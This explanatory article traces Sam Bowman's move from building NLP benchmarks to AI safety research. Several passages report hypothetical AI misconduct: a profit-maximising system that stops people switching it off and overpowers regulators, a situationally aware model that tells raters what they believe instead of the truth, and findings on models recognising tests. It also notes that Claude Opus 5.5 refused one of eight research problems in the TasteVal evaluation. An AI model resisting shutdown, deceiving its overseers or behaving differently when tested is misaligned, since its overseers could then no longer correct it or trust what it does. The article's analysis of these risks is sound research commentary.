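# Sam Bowman's move from language benchmarks to AI safety research

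## What did Bowman's benchmarks measure, and how quickly were they solved?

Samuel R. Bowman is a computational linguist who became known for building tests of how well computers understand English. He now does technical AI safety research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to his home page, he is on long-term leave from New York University, where he is an associate professor. His leave began in the summer of 2022, about eighteen months after a single system first passed the human score on the harder of his two best-known tests.

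Bowman's original field was natural language processing (NLP), in which researchers build and study computer systems that handle human language. They compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule and usually a public ranking called a leaderboard. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is better.

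Most of the systems that saturated Bowman's benchmarks learned in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns from a large body of raw text, for instance by filling in hidden words. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples of a specific task. Today's large language models (LLMs) learn the same way at far greater scale. Pretraining teaches them to predict what comes next in a text, and later training usually teaches them to follow instructions.

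In *Podcast episode*, an interview with Potts (2023), one of his former PhD supervisors, Bowman used BERT, a 2018 Google model, to explain what "alignment" means. He said that pretraining mostly gives BERT its grasp of English and some facts about the world, while fine-tuning mostly teaches it which task to do and what the answer labels mean. Alignment, like fine-tuning in this example, is about getting a system to pursue what its designers intend rather than making it more capable.

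### Sentence pairs

Bowman's first benchmarks tested natural language inference. A system reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport." Bowman liked the format because it tests understanding of meaning without requiring pictures or other contact with the physical world.

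When Bowman was a doctoral student at Stanford, there was too little data to train a neural network on this task. He remembers the best expert-written collection having about a hundred examples. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs collected from about 2,500 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three more captions: one definitely true of the scene, one possibly true and one definitely false. Because both captions in a pair were meant to describe one photo, they could be assumed to share their subject. Without that assumption, a boat sinking in the Pacific would not contradict a boat sinking in the Atlantic, since they could be different boats.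 Four more workers relabelled about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

Bowman drew two lessons from SNLI. The first was to avoid designing a dataset around a guess about which systems will solve it. His team had expected the best systems to compress each sentence into a single list of numbers, but the winning systems didn't work that way. The second, more worrying lesson was that an unimpressive system could get a high score. Almost all the sentence pairs described everyday photo scenes, such as children or dogs in a park, so a system could learn that a dog and a Frisbee in one sentence go with "outdoors" in the next.

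The follow-up, MultiNLI, was an attempt to catch such shortcuts. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains that only five genres came with training data, so researchers could test a system both on familiar genres and on five it had never seen. A system that had only learned the quirks of telephone transcripts, for example, should have done worse on the unfamiliar genres. To Bowman's surprise, even systems with little pretraining did about equally well on both. He told Potts that he still does not really know why, but guesses that the systems' shortcuts worked across genres. That is plausible, since the workers wrote for all ten genres under much the same instructions, and it would mean that the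 unseen genres were a weaker test for shortcuts than they seemed.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

MultiNLI became one of the nine tasks in GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which Bowman and five co-authors released in April 2018. The other tasks, all built on existing datasets, included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) let teams use any method to answer the test questions. Teams uploaded their answers to a website, which marked them mostly against labels that the organisers kept private and returned a score for each task and the plain average of all nine. Bowman recalls that the organisers nearly limited entries to one style of training but changed their minds at the last minute, which he thinks is a big part of why the field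 adopted GLUE.

The GLUE organisers' own best system averaged 70.0, and the organisers concluded that solving the benchmark was beyond current methods. BERT soon reached about 80. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a human score of 87.1. The top system scored 83.9 as of May 24, 2019. About six weeks later, a model called XLNet had 88.4.

A replacement for GLUE was already under way. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six chosen from about 30 proposals, leaving out those that BERT already did well on or that people could not do without long training. It also added questions about whole paragraphs and human scores for every task. BERT averaged 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related data, while people averaged 89.8. Wang and colleagues wrote that the gaps would be "challenging to close."

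*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that a Microsoft model of the same name had closed the overall gap. The model scored 89.9 on December 29, 2020, and a combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3 a week later.

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the paper | April 2018 | May 2019 |
| Tasks in the average | 9 | 8 |
| Organisers' best system at launch | 70.0 | 71.5 |
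| Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| Score above the baseline | 88.4 (early July 2019) | 89.9 (December 29, 2020) |
| Time from release | about 14 months | under 20 months |

Bowman told Potts that GLUE's designers had hoped it would offer "a long gradual slope", with room for systems of many levels of ability, but that the work happened "in a pretty short period of time." *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) acknowledges that all eight SuperGLUE tasks were "effectively saturated" within two years.

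### The task that papers left out

The speed is easiest to see in the Winograd task, which turns on pronouns that only everyday knowledge can resolve. In one SuperGLUE example, Mark tells Pete lies about himself and Pete puts them in a book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." Does "he" mean Pete? (No: Mark told the lies.)

In GLUE's version, 65% of the test answers were "no", so a program that always answered "no" scored 65.1%. None of the systems tested at GLUE's launch did better. Several papers suggested that the task was somehow broken, and the BERT paper left it out. Bowman remembers early papers that described GLUE as having eight tasks, with a footnote dismissing the ninth as impossible. But the crowdworkers Nangia and Bowman hired scored 95.9%, so the questions themselves were not the problem.

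SuperGLUE's version had 146 test questions. Always giving the more common answer scored 65.1%, and BERT scored 64.3%, about one question fewer. DeBERTa scored 95.9%, and people scored 100% on a sample. When they introduced SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues attributed BERT's failure mainly to the small training set of 554 examples. By then, other teams had reached 90.4% on the GLUE version by generating more training examples. In Bowman's account, better-trained versions of much the same systems began to solve a task that their makers had given up on.

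### What the human score was

"Human performance" meant the scores of briefly trained crowdworkers. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman gave each worker short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test questions. They called the result a conservative estimate. On the Quora task, the best system beat the workers by more than 12 points on one measure, but it had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. Nangia and Bowman also struggled to write instructions for that task that matched the official labels. Across GLUE, the workers led BERT by 6.6 points overall and by 10.2 points on questions where all five agreed.

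Four of the scores in SuperGLUE's human baseline came from earlier papers; for the rest, the organisers again used the majority vote of five crowdworkers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that on most tasks people had answered only a small sample of the questions given to systems, in one case 3%. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Some official answers were wrong. For example, one passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the answer key, washing your hair with shower gel is bad.

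These defects matter because the margin was so thin. The DeBERTa model that scored 89.9 beat people on three tasks and trailed them on five. It led on average only because it scored about nine points higher on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task; without that task, people would have led by more than a point. Declerck and colleagues single out MultiRC and ReCoRD, another task on which DeBERTa beat people, as tasks where poor or undisclosed pay may have lowered the human scores.

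Bowman and Dahl point out that a system can outscore any individual person without understanding the sentences better. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". A person gives their own opinion, while a system trained on thousands of labelled examples can predict the most common one. Bowman and Dahl also cite experiments in which leaderboard-topping systems failed dramatically on simple questions about the skills the leaderboards were supposed to cover. Pengcheng He and colleagues, who developed DeBERTa, called its result a milestone but wrote that the model was "by no means" at human level.

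*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objects more broadly to the word "general" in GLUE's name and framing, which suggests that success on a few particular English tasks is progress towards language understanding as a whole. That objection is fair, and a better human baseline would not answer it. But none of these criticisms casts doubt on the rise from 94 to 140 correct answers on the Winograd task, which shows that the systems had improved a great deal, however one judges the comparison with people.

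### How to repair a benchmark

Bowman and George Dahl, who was then at Google, wrote that benchmarking for natural language understanding "is broken". They set four requirements for a benchmark: a good score should reflect real skill at the task, the labels should be reliable, the test should detect small improvements, and it should discourage socially biased systems. They believed no benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four.

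Their proposed remedies were laborious. Experts would fill gaps in the crowdsourced questions and guide the workers as they wrote. Several people would check each label, and the organisers would either discard ambiguous questions or have systems predict how people's answers would divide. Separate tests would expose bias, although most papers using SuperGLUE had left out the result of its required gender-bias test.

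A benchmark's ability to detect small improvements depends largely on how many questions it has. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a system's errors, as does raising it from 98% to 98.1%, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that the second improvement takes a hundred times as much test data to detect reliably. On optimistic assumptions, 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Using harder questions is a cheaper way to detect such improvements, provided that their labels are sound.

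*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented another way to get hard questions, a website where people write questions to fool a current model and other people check the answers. The developers then train stronger models on the results and begin another round. Systems that scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI could not get past 50% on later rounds of one such collection. Kiela and colleagues argued that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems the public will use, and that a benchmark that keeps changing would not saturate as GLUE had.

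Bowman and Dahl objected that choosing questions because a particular model gets them wrong makes a test hard without making it accurate. Suppose the targeted model fails on 10% of ordinary questions, and the test consists only of those. A new model that fails on a different 10% will score far higher despite being no better, because the test leaves out the questions it gets wrong. In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman called the method "unfixably broken" as a source of test sets. The targeted model scores zero by construction, as would a person if the question-writers had targeted that person, so the absolute score is meaningless. He warned that it is easy to misread the score as evidence that systems in general are weak.

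Kiela and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They called the worry about models not yet built "a very valid criticism", and proposed attacking several different models at once and keeping the older tests in use alongside the new ones. They saw no dramatic differences between models in the data they had, but Bowman cites later experiments by Jason Phang and others in his talk as evidence that the method does distort rankings. Bowman has the stronger argument on the narrow question of ranking new models.

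The two sides disagreed less than the word "unfixably" suggests. When Potts, a co-author of the Dynabench paper, pressed Bowman on it in 2023, Bowman agreed that trying to break a system before the public does is valuable. He also liked one of Dynabench's own statistics, the share of attempts that fool the model, but he objected to the decision to give more prominence to test scores that compared one model with another.

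## Why did he urge NLP researchers to take AI risk seriously?

By 2021 Bowman thought many of his colleagues had not kept up with how fast their own systems were improving. Companies and the press exaggerated what language systems could do, and academic researchers often responded by making the systems sound weaker than they were. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) named this habit "underclaiming", which means stating or implying that AI systems can do less than they can.

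He posted the first version, *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (Bowman, 2021), on October 15, 2021, and presented the final one at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference. Bowman explained on an online forum for alignment researchers that he also meant the paper to introduce NLP researchers to concerns about AI risk. He had concluded from talking to people at conferences that a large majority of them either did not know the arguments or did not see how they related to language models.

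### Old failures, current systems

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could fool the best systems, but not people, by adding text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Bowman accepts that result but objects to later papers that cite it as a fact about systems in general. Tal Linzen, for example, used it in a prize-winning 2020 paper to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", although the systems Jia and Liang tested predated the era of pretraining in NLP.

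Bowman compared the best of those systems with two later ones. Scores are out of 100.

| System | Year | Original questions | Harder altered set | Easier altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the harder set, the score rose from 39 to 69 in two years, which cut the shortfall from 100 by about half. Bowman wrote that there was no reason to expect current failures to resemble the old ones in size or in kind. The table supports his point about size better than his point about kind, because the same added text that lowered ReasoNet's score by 42 points still lowered XLNet's by 20.

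The problem also arises in a subtler way because studying a model takes time. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 NLP conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, which was nearly three years old. A similar check of a conference later that year found a median lag of two years. Bowman accepts that researchers sometimes need an older model to reproduce an earlier finding. But readers of the literature would compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of a previous generation, and might conclude that the successes were not real. Newer models such as DeBERTa worked so much like BERT that researchers could have run the same tests on them with little extra effort. On the Winograd task, they would have reached the opposite conclusion, because BERT failed it and DeBERTa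 nearly solved it.

### What an argument about meaning does not predict

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text, with nothing outside the text to refer to, cannot in principle learn meaning. Bowman finds the proof convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world beyond it. But on that definition, a translation program could build a rich internal model of the world, use it to interpret every sentence, translate well, and still have no access to meaning, because it built the model from text alone. The argument therefore gives no basis for predicting how well a system will do on tasks that begin and end in text, and it settles little about models that also learn from labels or pictures.

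Papers citing Bender and Koller often drew stronger conclusions than they did. Utama and colleagues cited them to support a claim about performance, that fine-tuned models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in the data. Jang and Lukasiewicz cited them to motivate a new training technique, but it still trained the model on form alone, so if Bender and Koller's argument applied at all, it would apply to this technique too.

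Bowman's last group of cases involves scores on adversarial test sets, the kind that Dynabench produced. A model that errs on 500 of 10,000 ordinary questions is 95% accurate, but it scores zero on a test made of those 500. Quoting the zero without explaining how the questions were chosen badly misrepresents the model. Talmor and colleagues, for instance, cited results from such a test as showing that language models take no account of negation. Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", relied on a milder variant in which weak models filter the questions, and argued from the results that "no actual language understanding is taking place". Bowman grants that this filtering does not guarantee a zero, but says it can distort scores by any amount.

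### Hype or ordinary habits?

Bowman thanks Linzen and Anna Rogers for comments on drafts, and Deb Raji, lead author of the 2021 critique of "general" benchmarks, for discussing the ideas with him. His most detailed public answers to objections are in a forum thread about the first draft and in the interview with Potts.

One forum commenter agreed that the papers were misleading but doubted that their authors were trying to fight hype. The commenter argued that academics in many fields, including fields with no hype, understate existing methods because they want their own method to look like a big improvement, want their problem to look unsolved, and copy citations without checking them. As an example, the commenter pointed to a paper that cited Jia and Liang's result and then offered a fix for it, reasoning that someone worried about hype would not say systems can't do something while presenting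 one that can.

Bowman replied that an earlier draft had made much the same argument. He had switched to the explanation about hype partly because he was criticising people by name and wanted them to keep reading, so he gave them the kindest motive he could. He also thought the incentives the commenter described applied less well to the large share of NLP research that analyses models or builds datasets instead of proposing new methods. But he conceded that his framing was so charitable that it implied implausible motives for some authors.

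The commenter had the better explanation for several of the cases, and the final version of the paper is somewhat closer to it than the first. In the first abstract, Bowman attributed underclaiming to "an effort to avoid reinforcing widespread hype", but in the final one he says only that it is "often" a response to hype. He also warns in the final paper that a field may waste time on problems it no longer has, a point he said he had not thought of until the commenter raised it.

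His main remedy does not depend on the motive. Bowman proposed that anyone describing a model's failure on a test should make three things clear:

- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is significantly less capable than the current best;
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

Under this rule, a paper citing Jia and Liang would have to mention that the failures came from 2017 systems that had no pretraining and were tested on passages altered to fool them. Bowman modelled the rule on the Bender Rule, that NLP papers should state which languages they study. His rule covers only failures, which he defends by arguing that researchers routinely check whether a new model can repeat an old success but seldom check whether it repeats an old failure.

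### Who gets hurt

Bowman's first argument about harm is that exaggerating the weaknesses of language models does not help the people harmed by systems already in use. Suppose a company sorts job applications with a language model that works well for the company's purposes, and researchers then tell the company that such models do not understand language. The company can see that the model is useful, so it has little reason to believe the same researchers when they add, correctly, that the model is biased against some applicants.

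The mechanism is plausible, but Bowman gives no example of it happening. When another forum commenter asked about empirical evidence, he called its absence a missed opportunity. He suspected other applied sciences had gone through something similar, but knew of no good analogy.

Potts raised the opposite danger. He gets emails from people with alarming plans for AI systems, and gave the invented but typical example of someone using his model, trained on film reviews, to make predictions about job applications. He feels an urge to tell such people flatly that their plan cannot work, even if some version of it might, because saying so could prevent real harm. Bowman answered that his paper was about how researchers talk to one another, and fully agreed that hype was leading people into bad ideas. He said researchers could show rigorously that the job application plan would go wrong without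 making a sweeping claim about what models cannot do.

That answer works when someone has done the tests. Often nobody has, and Potts suggested that researchers may then have to stay silent about what they do not know, which is honest but does not much help the person writing the email.

### The case for catastrophic risk

Bowman's second argument was about the longer term. He expected language systems to improve over the coming decades even if research slowed, because cheaper computing would allow larger models. He predicted upheaval in education, medicine and law, and far more effective surveillance and misinformation. He argued that if researchers kept telling regulators and each other that systems were weaker than they were, nobody would prepare for these changes in time.

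Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk had begun to concentrate on language models, especially after the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and one foundation had put more than $200 million into the area. But they had little contact with NLP researchers, who rarely read their work. Bowman argued that the field should engage with them whether or not they were right. If they were right, NLP needed to put safety ahead of building larger models. If they were wrong, NLP researchers were well placed to correct the mistake, free the money for other uses and head off needless regulation.

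Bowman grouped the risks into four clusters. The first is that the companies or governments that build highly capable AI could use it to replace so much human labour, and persuade people so effectively, that nobody could hold them to account. The second is that a system might pursue the wrong objective, either because its designers specified a poor one or because training instilled a slightly different one. A measure that tracks what people want in familiar conditions can stop doing so when a powerful system pushes it to extremes.

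The third cluster is the instrumental convergence hypothesis, that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather money, computing power or influence, since these help with nearly everything. The fourth is that people may not foresee problems. It is hard to predict what a large neural network will do in a new situation, and users will want to deploy useful systems before anyone has shown them to be safe. Safe systems would therefore have to be almost as cheap and easy to build as unsafe ones.

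Bowman called none of these arguments conclusive, but wrote that all had "resisted straightforward attempts at falsification". That was weak evidence for them in 2021, because most of the claims were about systems that did not yet exist. But it does support his more modest conclusion that the arguments deserved consideration from people who knew how language models worked.

### The 2022 essay

The conference paper was mostly about citation habits. Bowman made the argument about risk directly in a 2022 essay on an NYU-hosted website, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*. He also used the essay to announce a new alignment research group at the university.

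Bowman's argument began with the speed of progress and the lack of any plan behind it. Systems had matched people on most of the benchmarks that the field had considered credible in 2018 or 2019, at a pace that shocked him and professional forecasters. Some of the most useful abilities were unplanned, such as GPT-3's skill at learning a task from a few examples and at working through problems in written steps. Companies could expect a larger model to repay its cost without knowing what it would be able to do. Bowman also doubted that even significant American or European regulation would delay progress worldwide by more than a couple of years.

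To show that academics were behind, he cited the claim that language models cannot handle negation, which he thought ten minutes with an OpenAI model would refute. He and Potts had argued about this on Twitter and found that both were right. Models did well when negation came up in a natural story, as in Bowman's prompts, and badly when Potts asked them to reason like a specialist in formal semantics. Potts concluded that nobody should trust such a model with a legal contract, and Bowman agreed that the models did badly on tests designed to stress them. Ten minutes with a model could therefore refute the claim that it had no grasp of negation, but not show that its grasp was reliable.

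Bowman's next premise was that "another decade or so" of similar progress would plausibly produce human-like behaviour on most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. If deep learning could reach that level at all, he thought it almost certainly would within a few decades. He excluded robotics from this forecast and set aside whether the systems would resemble people in any deeper sense.

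Four years later, models have passed leading human experts at some demanding kinds of reasoning and planning. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one of these, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. They set eight open-ended AI research problems and used a separate coding agent to run the experiments that the model or person chose. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did on average.

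Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much research lacks. Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight problems. Even so, few NLP researchers in 2022 would have expected a model to outdo them at planning experiments by 2026. Bowman's forecast covered most aspects of language, reasoning and planning, so this result does not fulfil it, but his timeline of "another decade" now looks cautious.

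### Power-seeking and situational awareness

Bowman wrote that with human-level systems, a government could assign the equivalent of a censor or an intelligence agent to every citizen. People would also give systems long-range goals. A model that could write a plan, carry out the steps and revise the plan as it went would be enough for this, without a new kind of AI.

Bowman gave the toy example of a system told to maximise a product's profits. A system pursuing a goal like that as well as possible has reason to stop anyone from switching it off and to acquire whatever power would help. Coercing customers would raise profits, and so would overpowering the regulators and managers who might intervene. He thought risks of this kind required a system that was competent enough and whose reasoning was too opaque for people to check reliably. It seemed plausible that making models larger would make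 them competent enough, and deep learning systems were already that opaque.

To deceive its operators or take power from them, a system needs a fairly clear picture of its situation, its operators and how they think. Researchers call this situational awareness, and Bowman acknowledged in 2022 that it "isn't something that we're seeing in current models." He found this only partly reassuring, because it also made the danger hard to study. If developers train a model to be truthful by rewarding answers that people rate highly, a model with little awareness might learn to tell the truth, but a sufficiently aware one might learn to say whatever its developers believe, true or not. The developers' ratings would not reveal the difference.

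Current models show signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of the headline findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that in 43% of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

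Recognising a test is only part of what Bowman described, and it does not show that a model is seeking power. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising tests changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. But Bowman's partial reassurance no longer holds. Researchers can now study the problem in real models, though they must use tests that the models may recognise.

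### Why NLP researchers, and aligned to whom?

Bowman expected some readers to dismiss his argument as effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has put money and people into AI safety. In the NYU essay, he said he was talking about effective altruism "a little, but not really". People in the movement had drawn his attention to some of the ideas, he wrote, but had "no special claim on them", and the basic premise deserved serious thought whatever its history. His practical ties to the movement were closer than that answer might suggest, though they don't affect whether the premises are true. He recommended a careers service with roots in the movement and disclosed that some of his group's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

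Bowman saw two choices if the claims about AI risk were true. The world could stop all research that might lead to powerful AI, but this would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance and would give up much of the technology's benefit. Or it could make sure that people built and used such systems responsibly. He preferred the second choice, which meant solving three hard problems: aligning systems with their operators' goals, getting every developer able to build such systems to use the alignment methods, and governing the operators. He estimated that a couple of hundred people were working on these problems, with about 0.1% as much funding as went into speeding up AI.

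Potts objected that the word "alignment" doesn't specify whose goals count. Developers could choose the goals of rich or poor people, or of people alive now or in the future, and any choice may harm the others. Bowman replied that researchers usually divide the question in two. Technical alignment is about making a system reliably do what "we" want, whoever "we" are, while AI governance is about who gets to decide. He was not sure he completely agreed with the division, since some technical work aims to teach particular values. But he thought that getting a system to pursue any chosen goal without going "off the rails" was hard and valuable in itself.

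Potts's objection is a fair one against alignment work done alone. A perfectly aligned system would make the government with a censor for every citizen more effective, because the censors would do as they were told. Bowman's essay allows for this by making governance a separate requirement, so his plan can work only if governance, its third part, works too. He did not expect to lead that part. He told Potts that a professor trained in linguistics and NLP was poorly placed to run policy efforts, though he was happy to help inform them.

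Bowman could offer technical skill, and many open problems in alignment looked to him like NLP research. One was finding out whether a model trained to be truthful on easy questions stays truthful on hard ones. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, he also argued for working on current models because more powerful systems might share building blocks with them. A dangerous failure found in a current model could therefore be an early look at a failure in a later one.

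## How many NLP researchers shared his concern, and how have his 2023 claims held up?

From conversations, Bowman had come to believe that most NLP researchers did not know the arguments about AI risk or saw no link between them and language models. He helped write a survey that asked several hundred researchers for their views. Colleagues handed out stickers for it in Dublin in May 2022, at the conference where he presented his paper on underclaiming.

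### Who answered

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of researchers in the field. Julian Michael led the project, and Bowman was the last of its eleven authors. People were eligible if they had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, and the team counted 6,323 who had. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. Of these, 327 were eligible, about 5% of the eligible population, and all the published results come from them.

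The team advertised on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, emailed the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and wrote personally to many of the most prolific authors. Michael also posted a call for participants on a linguists' mailing list. Each respondent could direct a $10 donation to one of four non-profits.

Respondents marked each of a series of opinionated statements as agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, and the instructions told people with even a slight leaning to pick a side. They could also say that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little to answer. Then they guessed what share of eligible researchers would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points. Michael and colleagues took the idea of asking for these guesses from a survey of philosophers. They wanted to find false beliefs about what colleagues think,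 which can lead people to defend views that almost everyone already holds, or to assume agreement where there is none.

Five of the statements relate to Bowman's concerns. Three mention or imply very capable AI, and two of these use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). The team deliberately left AGI undefined and asked people to use the definition they preferred.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
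|---|---|---|
| Understanding the possible development of AGI, with its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers" | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large-scale models, such as language models, has produced "significant steps toward the development of AGI" | 57% | 57% |
| Automation through AI "could plausibly lead to economic restructuring and societal changes" this century as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, or larger | 73% | 57% |
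| A catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" is a plausible result of "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" | 36% | 37% |
| With the computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

The percentages include weak agreement and leave out people who took no side, who were never more than a fifth of respondents.

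The survey's largest gap between predicted and actual opinion was on scaling. Respondents thought nearly half their colleagues believed that bigger versions of existing systems would be enough, but about one in six did. The statement is extreme, though, and respondents could reject it while still expecting a great deal from scale, as the majority who saw recent large models as steps toward AGI presumably did. Most respondents (88%) also said the field focused too much on optimising scores on benchmarks, Bowman's old speciality.

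### What the catastrophe figure means

The 327 respondents were far from a random sample, so the 36% may be off by more than the five points or so expected from random sampling alone. Americans were 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people from Asia and the Pacific were 8% of respondents and 26% of members. More than three-quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow the field, and many heard of the survey through the authors' networks. Michael and colleagues decided against reweighting the answers because the few respondents from Asia were probably unrepresentative of researchers there.

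It is unclear which way this skewed the result. Bowman's contacts may have been unusually worried about AI risk, but the donations suggest a mixed group. The largest share, $1,650, went to a fund run by GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, and $1,140 went to the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of effective altruism.

Selection bias also complicates the comparison between guesses and answers. Respondents were guessing about all eligible researchers, so they could have been right about the field even if their own views weren't typical of it. For example, most were academics, and they may have guessed correctly that industry researchers were more enthusiastic about scaling. But a 30-point gap is a lot to explain that way.

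The wording is also a problem because "plausible" can mean anything from barely possible to fairly likely. Some respondents thought the idea of AI starting a nuclear war was ridiculous, since nobody would give it the "big red button". Others imagined AI supplying one mistaken warning during a tense standoff. Neither scenario involves a system seeking power, Bowman's main worry. Some people also disagreed only because nuclear war was too high a bar, and would have accepted a milder statement, so Michael and colleagues think 36% understates the share of respondents who were seriously concerned about harm from AI.

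The pattern of answers is another reason for caution. The team looked for opinions that tended to go together and found that belief in a plausible catastrophe grouped with pessimism about the field, such as thinking that most NLP research is scientifically dubious. It was not among the main opinions in the cluster about fast progress toward AGI. These groupings are loose, each explaining only a small part of the variation. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were also more likely to consider a catastrophe plausible, which Michael and colleagues suggest may reflect the harm that technology has already done to these groups.

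The survey shows that around a hundred published researchers considered an AI catastrophe plausible, months before ChatGPT came out, and that their colleagues were not surprised. Researchers could no longer treat the idea as a fringe view from outside the field. But the survey does not show that a third of NLP researchers accepted Bowman's argument. Worry also did not always mean opposition, since 23% of respondents both thought a catastrophe plausible and expected NLP's future effect on the world to be good. Only 41% wanted governments to regulate NLP systems.

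### Eight claims for outsiders

By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had drawn lawmakers, journalists and scholars from many other fields into the debate. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, wrote for them. He collected other people's evidence for eight claims that he thought were fairly widely accepted among the researchers building the models, most of them at private companies:

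1. LLMs predictably become more capable as developers spend more, even without new ideas aimed at particular abilities.
2. Many important abilities appear unpredictably along the way.
3. LLMs often seem to learn and use representations of the outside world.
4. Nobody has a reliable way to steer their behaviour.
5. Experts cannot yet interpret their inner workings.
6. Human performance is not an upper limit on theirs.
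7. They need not express the values of their makers or of text from the web.
8. Brief interactions with them are often misleading.

Bowman said he did not mean the claims to settle what anyone should do, and he thought people outside the technical field should take the lead in deciding that. The journal *Critical AI*, which had organised a panel where he discussed some of the ideas, published the paper in 2024.

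### Does more spending predictably buy more ability?

The first claim rests on scaling laws. Developers train a series of small models, measure how badly each one predicts unseen text (its loss), and fit a curve that relates loss to model size, data and computation. They then extend the curve to predict the loss of a model they have not built. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed. Such forecasts made it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on a single training run.

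Bowman used the series from GPT to GPT-3 as his example of what scale can do. GPT could label short texts but could not generally write coherent ones. GPT-2 could write reasonably well, and GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks. The designs hardly differed, but training GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computation as training GPT.

On a typical scaling curve, each improvement of the same size takes more resources than the last. OpenAI's models did not show the expected slowdown in 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, analysed OpenAI's records and calculated that loss on OpenAI's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026).

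Bowman was right to expect continued improvement, but "predictably" needs a qualification, because a scaling law can forecast only what a known training method will do with more resources, not the arrival of a better method. Anyone who had extended the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have badly underestimated models' capabilities in 2026.

### Do abilities appear without warning?

Lower loss makes a model more useful on average, but developers cannot use it to predict which tasks the model will be able to do. Bowman compared investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box". He cited results on the 202 tasks in the BIG-Bench benchmark, where scores rose steadily on some as models grew, but jumped, stayed flat, fell or fluctuated on others.

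He also returned to the two unplanned abilities of GPT-3 that he had cited in 2022. Researchers seem to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could learn practical tasks from a few examples, and only several months after its public release that writing out its reasoning helped it.

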